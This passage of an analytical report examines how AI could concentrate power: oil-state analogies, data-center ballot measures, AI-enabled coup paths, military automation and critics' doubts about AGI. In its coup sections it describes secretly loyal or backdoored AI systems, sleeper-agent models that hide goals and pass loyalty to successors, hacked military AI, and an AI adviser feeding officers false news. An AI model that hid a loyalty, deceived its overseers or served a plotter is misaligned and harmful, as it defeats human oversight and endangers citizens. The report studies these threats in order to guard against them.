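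Norway is one of several exceptions. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) studied 12 countries that had passed the peak of their oil discoveries. They compared each with a weighted mix of countries that had been similar beforehand but had not had such a peak. On average, the oil countries ended up 8 percent less democratic than their comparison groups, but India and Colombia, already highly democratic, showed no significant change. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), using data on 100 developing countries, found signs of a curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that promote democracy. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, found that oil had not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana, a recent oil producer. Ross's review reports mixed evidence on democracies. Some studies find that oil stabilizes them, others find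 no such effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poor ones with weak institutions.

The evidence suggests that oil does more to stop countries from becoming democratic than to end established democracies. That is reassuring for Norway or the United States, but much less so for the billions of people who don't live in democracies.

Norway is still an easier case than full automation. Only about 30 percent of its government's revenue comes from oil, so most of the rest still depends on people who work and companies that employ them. Even Saudi Arabia, at about 75 percent, needs human soldiers and police. Oil has only reduced governments' dependence on people, whereas sufficiently advanced AI could end it. Wells also run dry, which gives an oil state some reason, absent with AI, to educate its citizens for other work.

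A comparison of two dictatorships by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. A government may therefore look after people whose work it doesn't need, as long as it fears they could revolt.

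*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the error obscures the fact that citizens there can live well and still have no way to remove their rulers.

### Could votes, shares and taxes replace work?

People don't need a wage to vote, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that they will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could ban AI from critical sectors, for example, or allow AI corporations to grow only if they have a good record. Retired people show that voters can be powerful without working. They have no labor to withdraw, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions.

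But pensioners live in a state that depends on other people's work. If a president ignored an election, officials and soldiers could refuse to obey, and workers could shut down the economy. Votes might count for less if nobody could do these things. The pensioner example shows that individual voters don't need economic leverage, but not that a whole electorate could do without it.

People could also own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could even invest the money for them. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. The notes accept that economic power would become much more concentrated. Their author guesses that a future in which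 everyone loses power, even though AI does what people intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It would make little difference to someone without capital or political influence whether a few billionaires or no humans remained in charge.

A public fund could spread ownership. Norway's is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. At a return of 4 percent after inflation, it could pay each citizen about $12,000 a year indefinitely, which is far less than a Norwegian wage. If AI made the fund ten times as valuable, the payment would be about $120,000. But the state owns the fund, so citizens would receive this money only as long as the government chose to pay it. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, though their owners would still depend on courts to protect them.

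Governments can also tax AI. *Position* supports a tax on the tokens that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Data centers should be easier to tax than most wealth, because their owners can't move them abroad once they are built. But Von Knebel reports that rich people who can't move their wealth, such as oil, have more reason to keep power away from the voters who would tax it. Those who can move their money tolerate democracy more easily, because they can escape high taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that heavy taxes on AI would also make governments less dependent on their citizens. Such a tax might work as Norway's oil fund did if a strong democracy passed it, but in a weak democracy it might mainly enrich the rulers.

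The most hopeful objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from very capable AI. But people may see little reason to respond while their incomes are rising, and in the simple models of automation, wages can stay high until machines take over the last tasks. By the time the loss was obvious, people would have less power to reverse it. The extra time is most useful if people act while governments and companies still need them.

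### Voters against data centers

In late 2026, American voters could still hinder AI companies. On November 3, voters favored limiting development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five outright bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments.

Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The Democrat Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat there after making data centers central to his campaign and calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centers.

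These voters still work and pay taxes, so the results can't show whether votes would be enough without economic leverage. But their power over data centers came from the town's right to refuse permission to use land, not from their work. A town could still ban a data center if every resident were retired.

That power is also limited. Some of the measures were only advisory, and a company that one town turns away can try the next. State governments can often overrule towns, and a state that relied on data centers for much of its revenue would have a strong motive to do so, just as an oil state does to keep its wells open. If the states with the most revenue from data centers became the quickest to cancel local bans, that would be a warning sign.

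### Where the critics' account stops

The critics already accept much of this argument. Brennan and colleagues credit unions with postwar wage gains, and Phillips calls on organized labor to confront the dangers of AI. Both assume that people who can withhold their work have some power over those who rule or employ them. There is some historical evidence for this assumption. According to *An overview of arguments for concern about automation*, protests by early factory workers put too little pressure on owners and governments to win better pay or conditions. In the later nineteenth century, jobs required more skill and workers became harder to replace. These workers won the right to strike and organize, and may then have used their strength to push for democratic change.

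When AI makes workers easier to replace, it reverses part of that history. The critics' account therefore explains how people could lose political influence while employers still need them. Workers may be watched too closely to organize, or may not strike for fear of losing their jobs.

A strike costs employers nothing once they no longer need the workers. Consumer boycotts have a similar weakness, since people with no income have no purchases to withhold. A campaign against a data center avoids this weakness as long as residents can vote and the government respects the result.

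## AI-enabled coups: what they require and what today's concentration supplies

A town's vote against a data center counts only while the government respects it, and a coup could end that in a day. Until now, coups have needed soldiers willing to take part or at least stand aside. AI could one day make their consent unnecessary. Today's AI industry supplies some of what a coup without soldiers would need, but not the most important part, a force of armed machines that obeys one person.

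### Why soldiers join a coup

Small groups have sometimes overthrown governments with far larger armies. Forethought cites the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, the 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon coup took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Forethought states. The plotters took the capital without firing a shot, but French paratroopers put M'ba back in office two days later, which makes Gabon a weaker example than it looks.

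In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh used 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 to explain why some coups succeed. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. He rejects the explanations that the side with more firepower wins, as in a battle, or that the side more soldiers prefer wins, as in an election. According to the defense magazine War on the Rocks, most participants told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They backed the side they thought would win, to protect themselves and the soldiers under them.

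Suppose an officer mildly prefers the government. Siding with the winner earns the officer 20 points if the government wins and nothing if the plotters win, while siding with the loser loses 100 points either way. The officer does better by joining the coup once its chance of success exceeds about 55 percent, because the danger of choosing the losing side then outweighs the preference for the government.

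Because every officer reasons this way, a belief that the coup will succeed can make it succeed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of Forethought, describes how plotters create this belief. They capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army might win this way even if most of the rest would rather keep the government, because the loyal soldiers don't know how many others feel the same.

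Singh's theory probably doesn't explain everything. Australian Outlook points out that some of the evidence has a simpler explanation, since higher-ranking plotters may also command more force. And the French paratroopers in Gabon did not wait to see which side the local soldiers would join.

For the same reason, military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies. Soldiers there are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so anyone who joined a plot would expect to lose. According to Forethought, coups tend to happen in countries that mix elements of democracy and autocracy.

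### Sixty helpers or one model

AI might make coups easier mainly by reducing the number of people who have to agree. If a coup needs sixty helpers and each agrees with probability 0.9, the probability that all sixty agree is 0.9^60, or about 0.002. If it needs only ten, the probability is about 0.35. Needing fifty fewer people therefore seems to make success almost 200 times as likely.

This calculation is misleading because it assumes that the soldiers decide independently. Suppose instead that the plotters' announcement has a 90 percent chance of convincing everyone and a 10 percent chance of convincing nobody. Each soldier still has a 90 percent chance of joining, but so does the whole group, whether it has ten soldiers, sixty or six hundred. In real coups, soldiers' decisions are partly linked, and most soldiers only have to stay in their barracks for the coup to succeed.

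The number of helpers matters more before the announcement, when plotters have to recruit in secret and nobody has much reason to expect success. If each person they approach has a 2 percent chance of reporting them, the plot has an 82 percent chance of staying secret after ten approaches but only a 30 percent chance after sixty. Machines that do the helpers' work would make this stage much safer for the plotters.

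AI helpers' decisions are also more closely linked than human helpers' decisions. Sixty copies of the same model, with the same instructions, will usually all help or all refuse. If they help, the plotter has a whole force without having to persuade anyone else. Human plotters also never know in advance which of their colleagues would support a coup. Forethought adds that a plotter who could tell this about AI systems would run much less risk.

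### How AI could come to serve a plotter

In their April 2025 report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, in which an institution openly builds its AI workforce to obey one person or a small group. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander in chief, as soldiers do. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict.

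Such an arrangement might be legal in the United States. Davidson thinks the Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control over the military, but he told AXRP that it doesn't mention a robot army and might not forbid one. Current military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgments to its human operators. If an army kept that rule after removing the operators, no one would be left to judge whether orders were legal, even if no one had decided to abolish that check.

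An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but covertly serves someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought considers the deception in these models basic and easy to discover, and says that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty would take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. Once AI does the work of developing AI, a chief executive might need no human help to create a secret loyalty. Secretly loyal systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, eventually including systems used by the army.

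The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to capabilities nobody else can match. One developer could pull far ahead through the research feedback loop, or a government could merge the leading projects into one. Access can also narrow inside a company. Today many researchers need its best models to do their jobs, but if AI replaced the researchers, only a few executives might still use those models. Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system that matched a human expert. The range is wide because estimates of the human brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand.

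These risk factors can reinforce one another. For example, an executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal could use it to build secret loyalties into military products. But all three factors depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Forethought adds that singular and secret loyalties also depend on governments and armies using the systems in important roles. Without military use, even a highly capable model would give its developer very little force.

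### Coups that use military AI

The most direct path to a coup is a flawed command structure in which military robots obey one person even when an order is illegal. That person could then use them against the government. A president could acquire such robots openly, given enough political support for the purchase. Davidson thinks this path is plausible even for a leader without exclusive access to better AI, because the strategy is obvious.

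Someone outside the chain of command could instead rely on robots with secret loyalties, which would behave normally until the person they really served gave them orders. Davidson suggests that secretly loyal robots making up 10 percent of the army might be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

A plotter might also take over military AI by hacking it. Forethought thinks one group could compromise many systems at once if its cyber capabilities were far ahead of everyone else's and the systems shared weaknesses. Shared weaknesses would be likely if one company's AI had designed most of the systems in a hurry.

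The last path doesn't require the state to have automated its own army. Someone with exclusive access to AI that designs and manufactures weapons might build a separate force quickly and in secret. Today this would take a great many people, some of whom would talk. Forethought thinks a company is more likely to build up ordinary factories and robots first, then convert them when the government tries to break it up. (A company that outgrew the state would not need a coup.)

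### Coups without armed robots

AI could also help with older methods, such as democratic backsliding. This has already occurred in relatively mature democracies, and Forethought names Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. In the AXRP interview, Davidson calls Venezuela the best example. It was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 observers widely considered it authoritarian. Leaders usually fill courts and legislatures with supporters and change the law to give themselves more power, and there may be no single day on which democracy ends.

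Such leaders still depend on officials who may refuse. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, and so did his deputy, before a third official carried out the order. The two resignations alerted the public to what Nixon was doing. An AI system that carried out the order immediately would have given no such warning.

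AI could also let a government use more fully the powers it already has. Many laws go partly unenforced because agencies lack staff. If AI did the work cheaply, a leader could order thorough tax audits of opponents and leave supporters alone, and each audit might be legal. A leader with exclusive access to more capable AI could get better advice on elections, alliances and legal loopholes, but it's unclear how much better that advice could be than a good human strategist's. Davidson expects strategic planning to improve later than programming or mathematics, because developers can't score a political plan automatically.

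In a more traditional coup, AI could help plotters convince soldiers that the coup had already succeeded. Suppose most officers ask the same AI system for strategic advice, and the plotters gain control of it. They could use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support. This would be like capturing the radio station, except that each officer would hear the news privately from a source they trust. The deception would be fragile, because officers could discover it by phoning one another or using a second AI system.

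### What market control, surveillance and automation contribute

The table compares what today's three mechanisms could contribute to each path with what would still be missing.

| Path | Market control | Surveillance | Replacement of workers | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots openly loyal to a leader | Little, since a government can choose among suppliers | Shows which officials might object | General progress in automation | Robot soldiers, and command rules that let one person use them |
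| Secretly loyal military AI | A supplier that the army can't replace or check | Little | Fewer engineers who might notice | Robot soldiers, and a loyalty that survives testing |
| Hacking | Similar software in many weapons | Little | Fewer people who could take over by hand | Robot soldiers, and a large lead in cyber capabilities |
| Secret build-up of force | Money, chips and technical skill | Little | Factories that run without workers | Very advanced weapons design, and production that nobody stops |
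| Backsliding | Little, unless a leader controls the developer | Records on opponents and officials | Officials whom the leader can replace | A leader willing to break the rules, and institutions that give way |
| Traditional military coup | One AI adviser that most officers use | Shows who might resist | Possible unrest over lost jobs | Control of the adviser, and some human soldiers |

Surveillance comes closest to supplying what a path to a coup requires, because leaders who erode democracy already control the state's records and police. It is much less useful to a company, which would first have to gain access to those records.

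Market control matters most when the plotter runs an AI company, but it has not been enough in the past. Arms manufacturers have long had more weapons than anyone except governments, yet Davidson knows of none that used its own products to stage a coup. Davidson gives two reasons in the AXRP interview. A manufacturer needs soldiers, who are loyal to the state, to operate its weapons. Armies also buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI company could act without other manufacturers. As long as soldiers operate the weapons, however, even a company with a monopoly would face much the same obstacle that arms manufacturers always have.

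Companies have helped to overthrow governments abroad. The usual examples are American fruit companies in poor countries, and Davidson mentions one that arranged a military coup to protect its interests. That company worked through local soldiers, and an AI company might likewise find it easier to support an ambitious general or president than to raise its own army.

Replacing civilian workers with AI may do more to keep a coup's leaders in power than to help them seize it, because a coup would still depend on soldiers as much as before. Automation can cause unrest, which Forethought links to a higher risk of coups, and it can weaken strikes against a new regime. According to Davidson, a military government in Ghana eventually returned power to civilians because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. Rulers who no longer needed those people's work could have held out longer.

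Davidson told AXRP that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was perhaps 10 percent, but called this number "very made up." He considered some steps likely, such as a few companies developing superintelligent AI, but gave perhaps two others a chance of about 40 percent each. Someone must be willing to do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, and the attempt must succeed. Together, these two steps give a risk of 16 percent. If company leaders and presidents each posed an independent risk of that size, the total would be 29 percent. If the two doubtful steps instead had a 15 percent chance each, the risk from either group alone would be only about 2 percent. The result depends mostly on what people would be willing to do and whether they would succeed, and market shares are weak evidence about either.

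Davidson thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed many of the checks that a plotter would have to overcome in the United States. AI might make the existing autocracies there permanent.

### Military automation in late 2026

The United States is reorganizing its armed forces to use many more unmanned weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

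The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7 and wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 internal memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters and help industry produce cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers.

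There are good military reasons for this. A cheap drone can destroy a much more expensive weapon, and an army that buys drones through many separate offices may get too few, too late. Any country that expected to fight a modern war might do the same, so the plan is not evidence that anyone intends a coup. Unmanned weapons also aren't necessarily autonomous, and a person who steers a drone or approves its targets can refuse to do so.

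The legal details may matter more than the number of drones. Congress has to authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." That may be an ordinary way to avoid delay. It would be more worrying if the Pentagon used such workarounds to decide whose orders autonomous weapons obey, because Congress would then have no say in a decision that could determine its own survival.

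International rules on autonomous weapons are at least two years away. On November 21, 2026, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks fall under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for weakening the outcome.

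A treaty requiring a person to approve every attack would ensure that someone could refuse an order to fire on fellow citizens. But plotters ready to overthrow their own constitution would be unlikely to obey a treaty, so it would help mainly if it stopped armies from buying weapons that can work without human approval.

Activists cited by ABC News say that armed drones that strike targets independently have been used in a few conflicts, but not widely. These drones are still far from being able to replace soldiers, who also guard buildings, detain people and deal with crowds. No one can yet stage a coup by taking over an automated army, because no such army exists.

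### Could rivals, tests or shortages stop a plot?

If a plotter can use AI to seize power, others should be able to use AI to prevent it. This is a good objection to scenarios that rely on exclusive access, at least for now. The leading American developers have models of similar ability, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. An opposition party could get strategic advice almost as good as the president's.

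The objection is much weaker against openly loyal robots, because what they do depends on who chose their software rather than on who has the most capable model. Davidson notes that nobody outside the government can install their own AI on the army's machines. A court's AI might explain very well why an order is illegal, but the robots would still follow the order.

Armies can also test the AI systems they buy. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues that Forethought cites, teams that could examine a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Detection therefore seems possible with enough access, but a company that had hidden a loyalty in its model would have reason to refuse that access. An auditor may also know less than the company about how to hide a loyalty.

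A plotter would also have to worry that, if a copy of the model survived, someone might expose the plot years later with a better test. Davidson told AXRP that an army would probably use hundreds of different AI systems, some built by other contractors, rather than thousands of copies of one obedient robot. The army's own security staff would be looking for foreign spies. Making all of these systems obey the same person might be too hard even for a company far ahead in AI. This difficulty is one of the better reasons to doubt that a company could stage a coup, but it offers less protection against a president, who can demand obedience openly.

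The interviewer, Daniel Filan, argued that a company executive who has taught an AI system to deceive everyone else should wonder whether it is deceiving the executive too. He suggested that an executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a hostile AI. Davidson replied that the company might have better tests than outsiders and so have good reason to trust its system, but accepted that this fear could deter a plotter if the plot required rushing AI into the army faster than the company otherwise would have.

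Robots also need factories, chips, electricity and spare parts, and suppliers in several countries could refuse to provide them. This dependence is a serious obstacle to building a private army in secret. Forethought replies that sufficiently advanced AI could design and manufacture weapons very quickly without human workers. There would then be no workers who might reveal the project, but it would still require materials and a place to build. Davidson acknowledges that the fastest versions of this path depend on the more science-fiction-like claims about superintelligent AI.

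Supply chains matter much less if the plotter takes over robotic weapons that the state has already bought, because they would only have to work for days. An embargo could still weaken the new regime later, as the machines wore out, though a government in control of a large industrial country might be able to make what it needed.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The most direct protection would be to train military AI to obey the law rather than any individual. This could work better than relying on human conscience, because such a system would not respond in the same way to fear or to the belief that everyone else has already joined the coup. If one copy refused to take part, the others would probably refuse too.

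But plotters usually claim to be acting legally. A president might declare an emergency while a court says the declaration is invalid, and the AI would have to decide which of them to obey. It may know less about what is happening than a soldier on the street, and someone could feed it false reports. Forethought also warns that a leader with powerful AI advisers could search for a legal loophole that human soldiers would reject but an AI that interprets rules literally would accept. Telling the AI to follow the courts doesn't fully solve this, because judges could then stage a coup themselves. Davidson suggests having the AI predict what judges would decide if they were acting reasonably and in good faith. Human soldiers already make judgments of this kind, but they don't all make the same mistake at once, as copies of one AI could.

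Too much obedience to the law can also cause harm. Filan pointed out to Davidson that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. An army of perfectly law-abiding machines would have defended the colonial government, and one today would defend a dictatorship whose laws gave the dictator complete power. Davidson had no complete answer, and said that once a country automates its army, it will have built in some response to a constitutional crisis whether or not anyone has thought about it.

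Even well-designed refusal may not be enough. If most of an army's AI systems refuse to take part in a coup but do nothing to stop it, the minority that obeys the coup's leaders can still win, just as a few soldiers can win while the rest stay in their barracks. To prevent this, the machines would have to actively defend the constitution, deciding for themselves when to use force against their commanders. Few governments would buy such weapons. The Pentagon refused to let Anthropic rule out two uses of its model, and it would probably object much more strongly to weapons that could overrule its generals.

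## The capabilities each scenario needs and the ones critics deny

Doubts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) count heavily against some scenarios but hardly at all against others. Some scenarios depend on machines that don't yet exist. In December 2026, no army could buy a weapon that could overrule its generals, or even a robot that fully replaces a private. Several other feared outcomes, including a country losing its democracy and one company coming to dominate the AI market, could happen with existing systems.

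### How capable the AI has to be

The table lists the weakest AI that each outcome would require.

| Scenario | Least capability needed | Did AI have it in December 2026? | Needs AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market dominance by one developer | Products that people pay for, and frontier models that few companies can afford to build | Yes | No |
| Lasting surveillance | Cheap recognition of faces and cheap reading of messages | Yes | No |
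| Backsliding | None, though AI that does officials' work removes people who might refuse | Yes, for some of the work | No |
| Coup without military AI | None, though an AI adviser that most officers trusted could help the plotters | Yes, but no army is known to rely on one adviser | No |
| Coup with military AI | Armed robots that guard buildings, detain people and control crowds without operators | No | Probably not |
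| Gradual disempowerment | AI that does most of the office, creative and government work that institutions depend on | Only in part | Yes, or something close |
| Full obsolescence of labor | AI and robots that do every job for less than a person can live on | No | Yes, and cheap, skillful robots too |

Market dominance, surveillance, democratic backsliding and a traditional coup don't require AGI. Venezuela's leaders, for example, dismantled a democracy without language models. Better AI would make them easier, but the obstacles today are rival developers, courts, officials who refuse orders and soldiers who stay loyal, not the lack of better AI. Someone who is certain that AGI is impossible therefore has little reason to worry less about these outcomes. The exception is a sudden lead of several years over every rival, which would require AI that can automate AI research.

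A coup with robot soldiers depends more on physical skill than on brilliant reasoning. A robot that could hold a checkpoint, search a car and handcuff the driver might be useless at writing a legal brief, and so fall well short of AGI. In a 2023 essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, but that military AI of limited intelligence could be just as concerning as superintelligent AI. Forethought also considers plotters who build a secret army or hack someone else's, so it sets the bar higher, at AI that surpasses top experts in weapons development and strategy. A president whose robots openly obeyed him would not need AI with those abilities.

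AI developers are aiming for far more than most of these scenarios require. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes a system that works alone for days or weeks at a time and runs as millions of copies, each about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei adds that it may be limited by how quickly the physical world responds. A coup that relied on robots, for example, would still require the robots to be built first.

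Gradual disempowerment has no sharp threshold, since each ministry or company that hands over part of its work to AI depends a little less on people. It could begin well before AGI, but it would stall if AI remained unable to do most of the work. Full obsolescence needs more than AGI, because AI that could do everything lawyers and accountants do would still leave people physical work such as plumbing. If critics are right that AGI won't be built, full obsolescence won't happen and gradual disempowerment would stop partway.

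### What the critics deny

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna go furthest in rejecting the industry's claims. They combine arguments about words, performance and motives, and evidence against one argument does not necessarily weaken the others.

Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, gives the fullest version of the argument about words. Bender holds that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Its inventors put it in a grant proposal in 1955, and she thinks it was a marketing term even then. Today people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces or generate text. In her view, intelligence is ill-defined, so attempts to define AI by comparison with people tend to fail. Bender avoids the term where she can. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible”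 Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines."

Bender argues that a company claiming its model can reason is extrapolating from a finite set of test questions. She considers the claim unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers. The model may only be producing likely words, while the people testing it read reasoning into them. On a KQED podcast, she said the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do." Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, quotes Gebru calling the field "corporate-driven and sloppy," partly because researchers test models on data they trained them on.

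Gebru and Bender applied these doubts to that summer's AI news in a September 22, 2026 op-ed, "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype." Its Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender 2026), discusses a series of hacking incidents involving AI models and two announcements of mathematical breakthroughs. It argues that the hacks resulted from poor security and that the mathematics was less novel than it looked. In October, AI Now Institute researcher Boyan Milanov likewise held the companies responsible for neglecting standard security. Poor security is a strong reason to blame the companies but weak evidence that the models lack ability, because a model still has to find and exploit the weaknesses.

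The argument about motives is that the companies gain from sounding dangerous. In September, Bender and Hanna's podcast episode, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), looked for the core motivations behind Sam Altman's announcement that we are already in "the Singularity" and essays on superhuman AI by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. By November, the notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) criticized "'AI safety' grifters" courted by leading Democrats. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) suggests that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment.

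In a November interview with Duran, Gebru said she keeps having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist." When they ask how she knows, she replies that she isn't the person they should be asking. It's fair to leave the burden of proof with anyone who says a machine god is here, but that doesn't help someone estimate how likely a dangerous system is in ten years. Gebru also linked the companies' warnings to their planned stock market listings, then said they were using the same warnings as an excuse not to list. Her explanation fits both choices, so it can't be tested by watching whether a company lists. Even if the companies profit from their warnings, the warnings may still be right.

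Other critics' arguments don't depend on what AI can do. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), the executive summary of *Artificial Power*, treats the harm as real however well the technology works. In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green of the University of Michigan turns this into a theory. He argues that hype is a problem because it helps the industry gain power and resources and spread AI before the public has had a say, and he proposes organized opposition as the remedy. Most people who object to hype say instead that it's inaccurate and propose to teach the public more about AI. Since Green's account doesn't assume that AI is weak, stronger AI doesn't refute it.

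Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject visions of superintelligence but accept that AI will matter enormously. They set out this position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Some readers took the word to mean that AI was unimportant, so *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI transformative. They expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

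Several skeptics fall between these views. Karpf (2026) wrote in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* that AI "isn't vaporware" but that the AI future "ABSOLUTELY is." Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer interviewed by Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" but did not call the idea absurd. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. If Newport is right, a false belief in superintelligence could still push governments and companies into dangerous decisions.

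### A conditional claim

The AI Now Institute doubts that AGI is coming, but it conceded in 2025 that "power would be further concentrated if AGI ever were achieved", and so accepted much of what safety researchers say about AGI's effects on the market.

AI Now's claim about who would benefit if AGI arrived depends on who holds the chips, data and customers. Evidence that AGI is far away makes the outcome less likely, but it doesn't change who would benefit if it arrived. Similarly, whether a village would flood if a dam broke depends on where the village lies, not on how sound the dam is.

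Suppose a critic sees a 2 percent chance of AGI within twenty years and a safety researcher sees a 50 percent chance. Both think AGI, if it came, would have a 60 percent chance of bringing a dangerous concentration of power. The critic then puts the risk at 1.2 percent and the researcher at 30 percent, so they would set very different priorities, even though they disagree only about how likely AGI is. If new results persuaded the critic to raise the chance of AGI to 20 percent, the critic's estimate of the risk would rise to 12 percent, even with the same views about companies and politics.

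However, AI Now's concession is only about companies getting more powerful, which is far less extreme than a president with a robot army or an economy without workers. Someone can accept it and still expect courts and voters to cope.

AI Now's claim that AGI would benefit today's giants is in tension with one of its reasons for doubting AGI. The institute says the giants would benefit because progress has come from scale and they own the means to scale, but it also doubts that scale will lead to AGI. If AGI instead came from a new method that needed few chips, the giants would lose part of their advantage, and a newcomer might get there first. The giants would still have money, data and customers, and could try to buy or copy the newcomer, so the claim remains plausible, but it is less certain who would dominate.

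### What the survey of researchers measured

AI Now supported its doubts by citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of those surveyed, 76 percent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI Now also reported that 84 percent considered the neural network designs behind large models insufficient for AGI.

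These were reasonable figures to cite against companies raising money on the promise that scale would be enough. They are much weaker evidence that AGI isn't coming, because researchers can doubt one route and expect another to work. Suppose a respondent gives scaling a 20 percent chance of producing AGI, and new methods a 50 percent chance if scaling fails. This person would be among the 76 percent but would put the total chance of AGI at 60 percent.

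The answers are also out of date. Since AI Now cited them in mid-2025, models have improved without much growth in training compute, so developers have found ways to improve them besides scaling. That may even mean the 76 percent were right about scaling, but their answer still gives little reason to dismiss AGI, and no reason to dismiss surveillance or backsliding, which don't require AGI.

Skeptics can also argue from history. AI Now recounts that in the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that also relied on more computing power and data, and that failed by its own standards. Bender's article describes earlier disappointments, including the funding cuts that followed critical reports on AI research in the United States in 1966 and in Britain in 1973. Promises about AI have often been wrong, which is a good reason to discount new ones. But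 funders lost faith in those programs because the promised results didn't appear, and as of late 2026 many of those results have appeared.

### Proofs that leave little room for illusion

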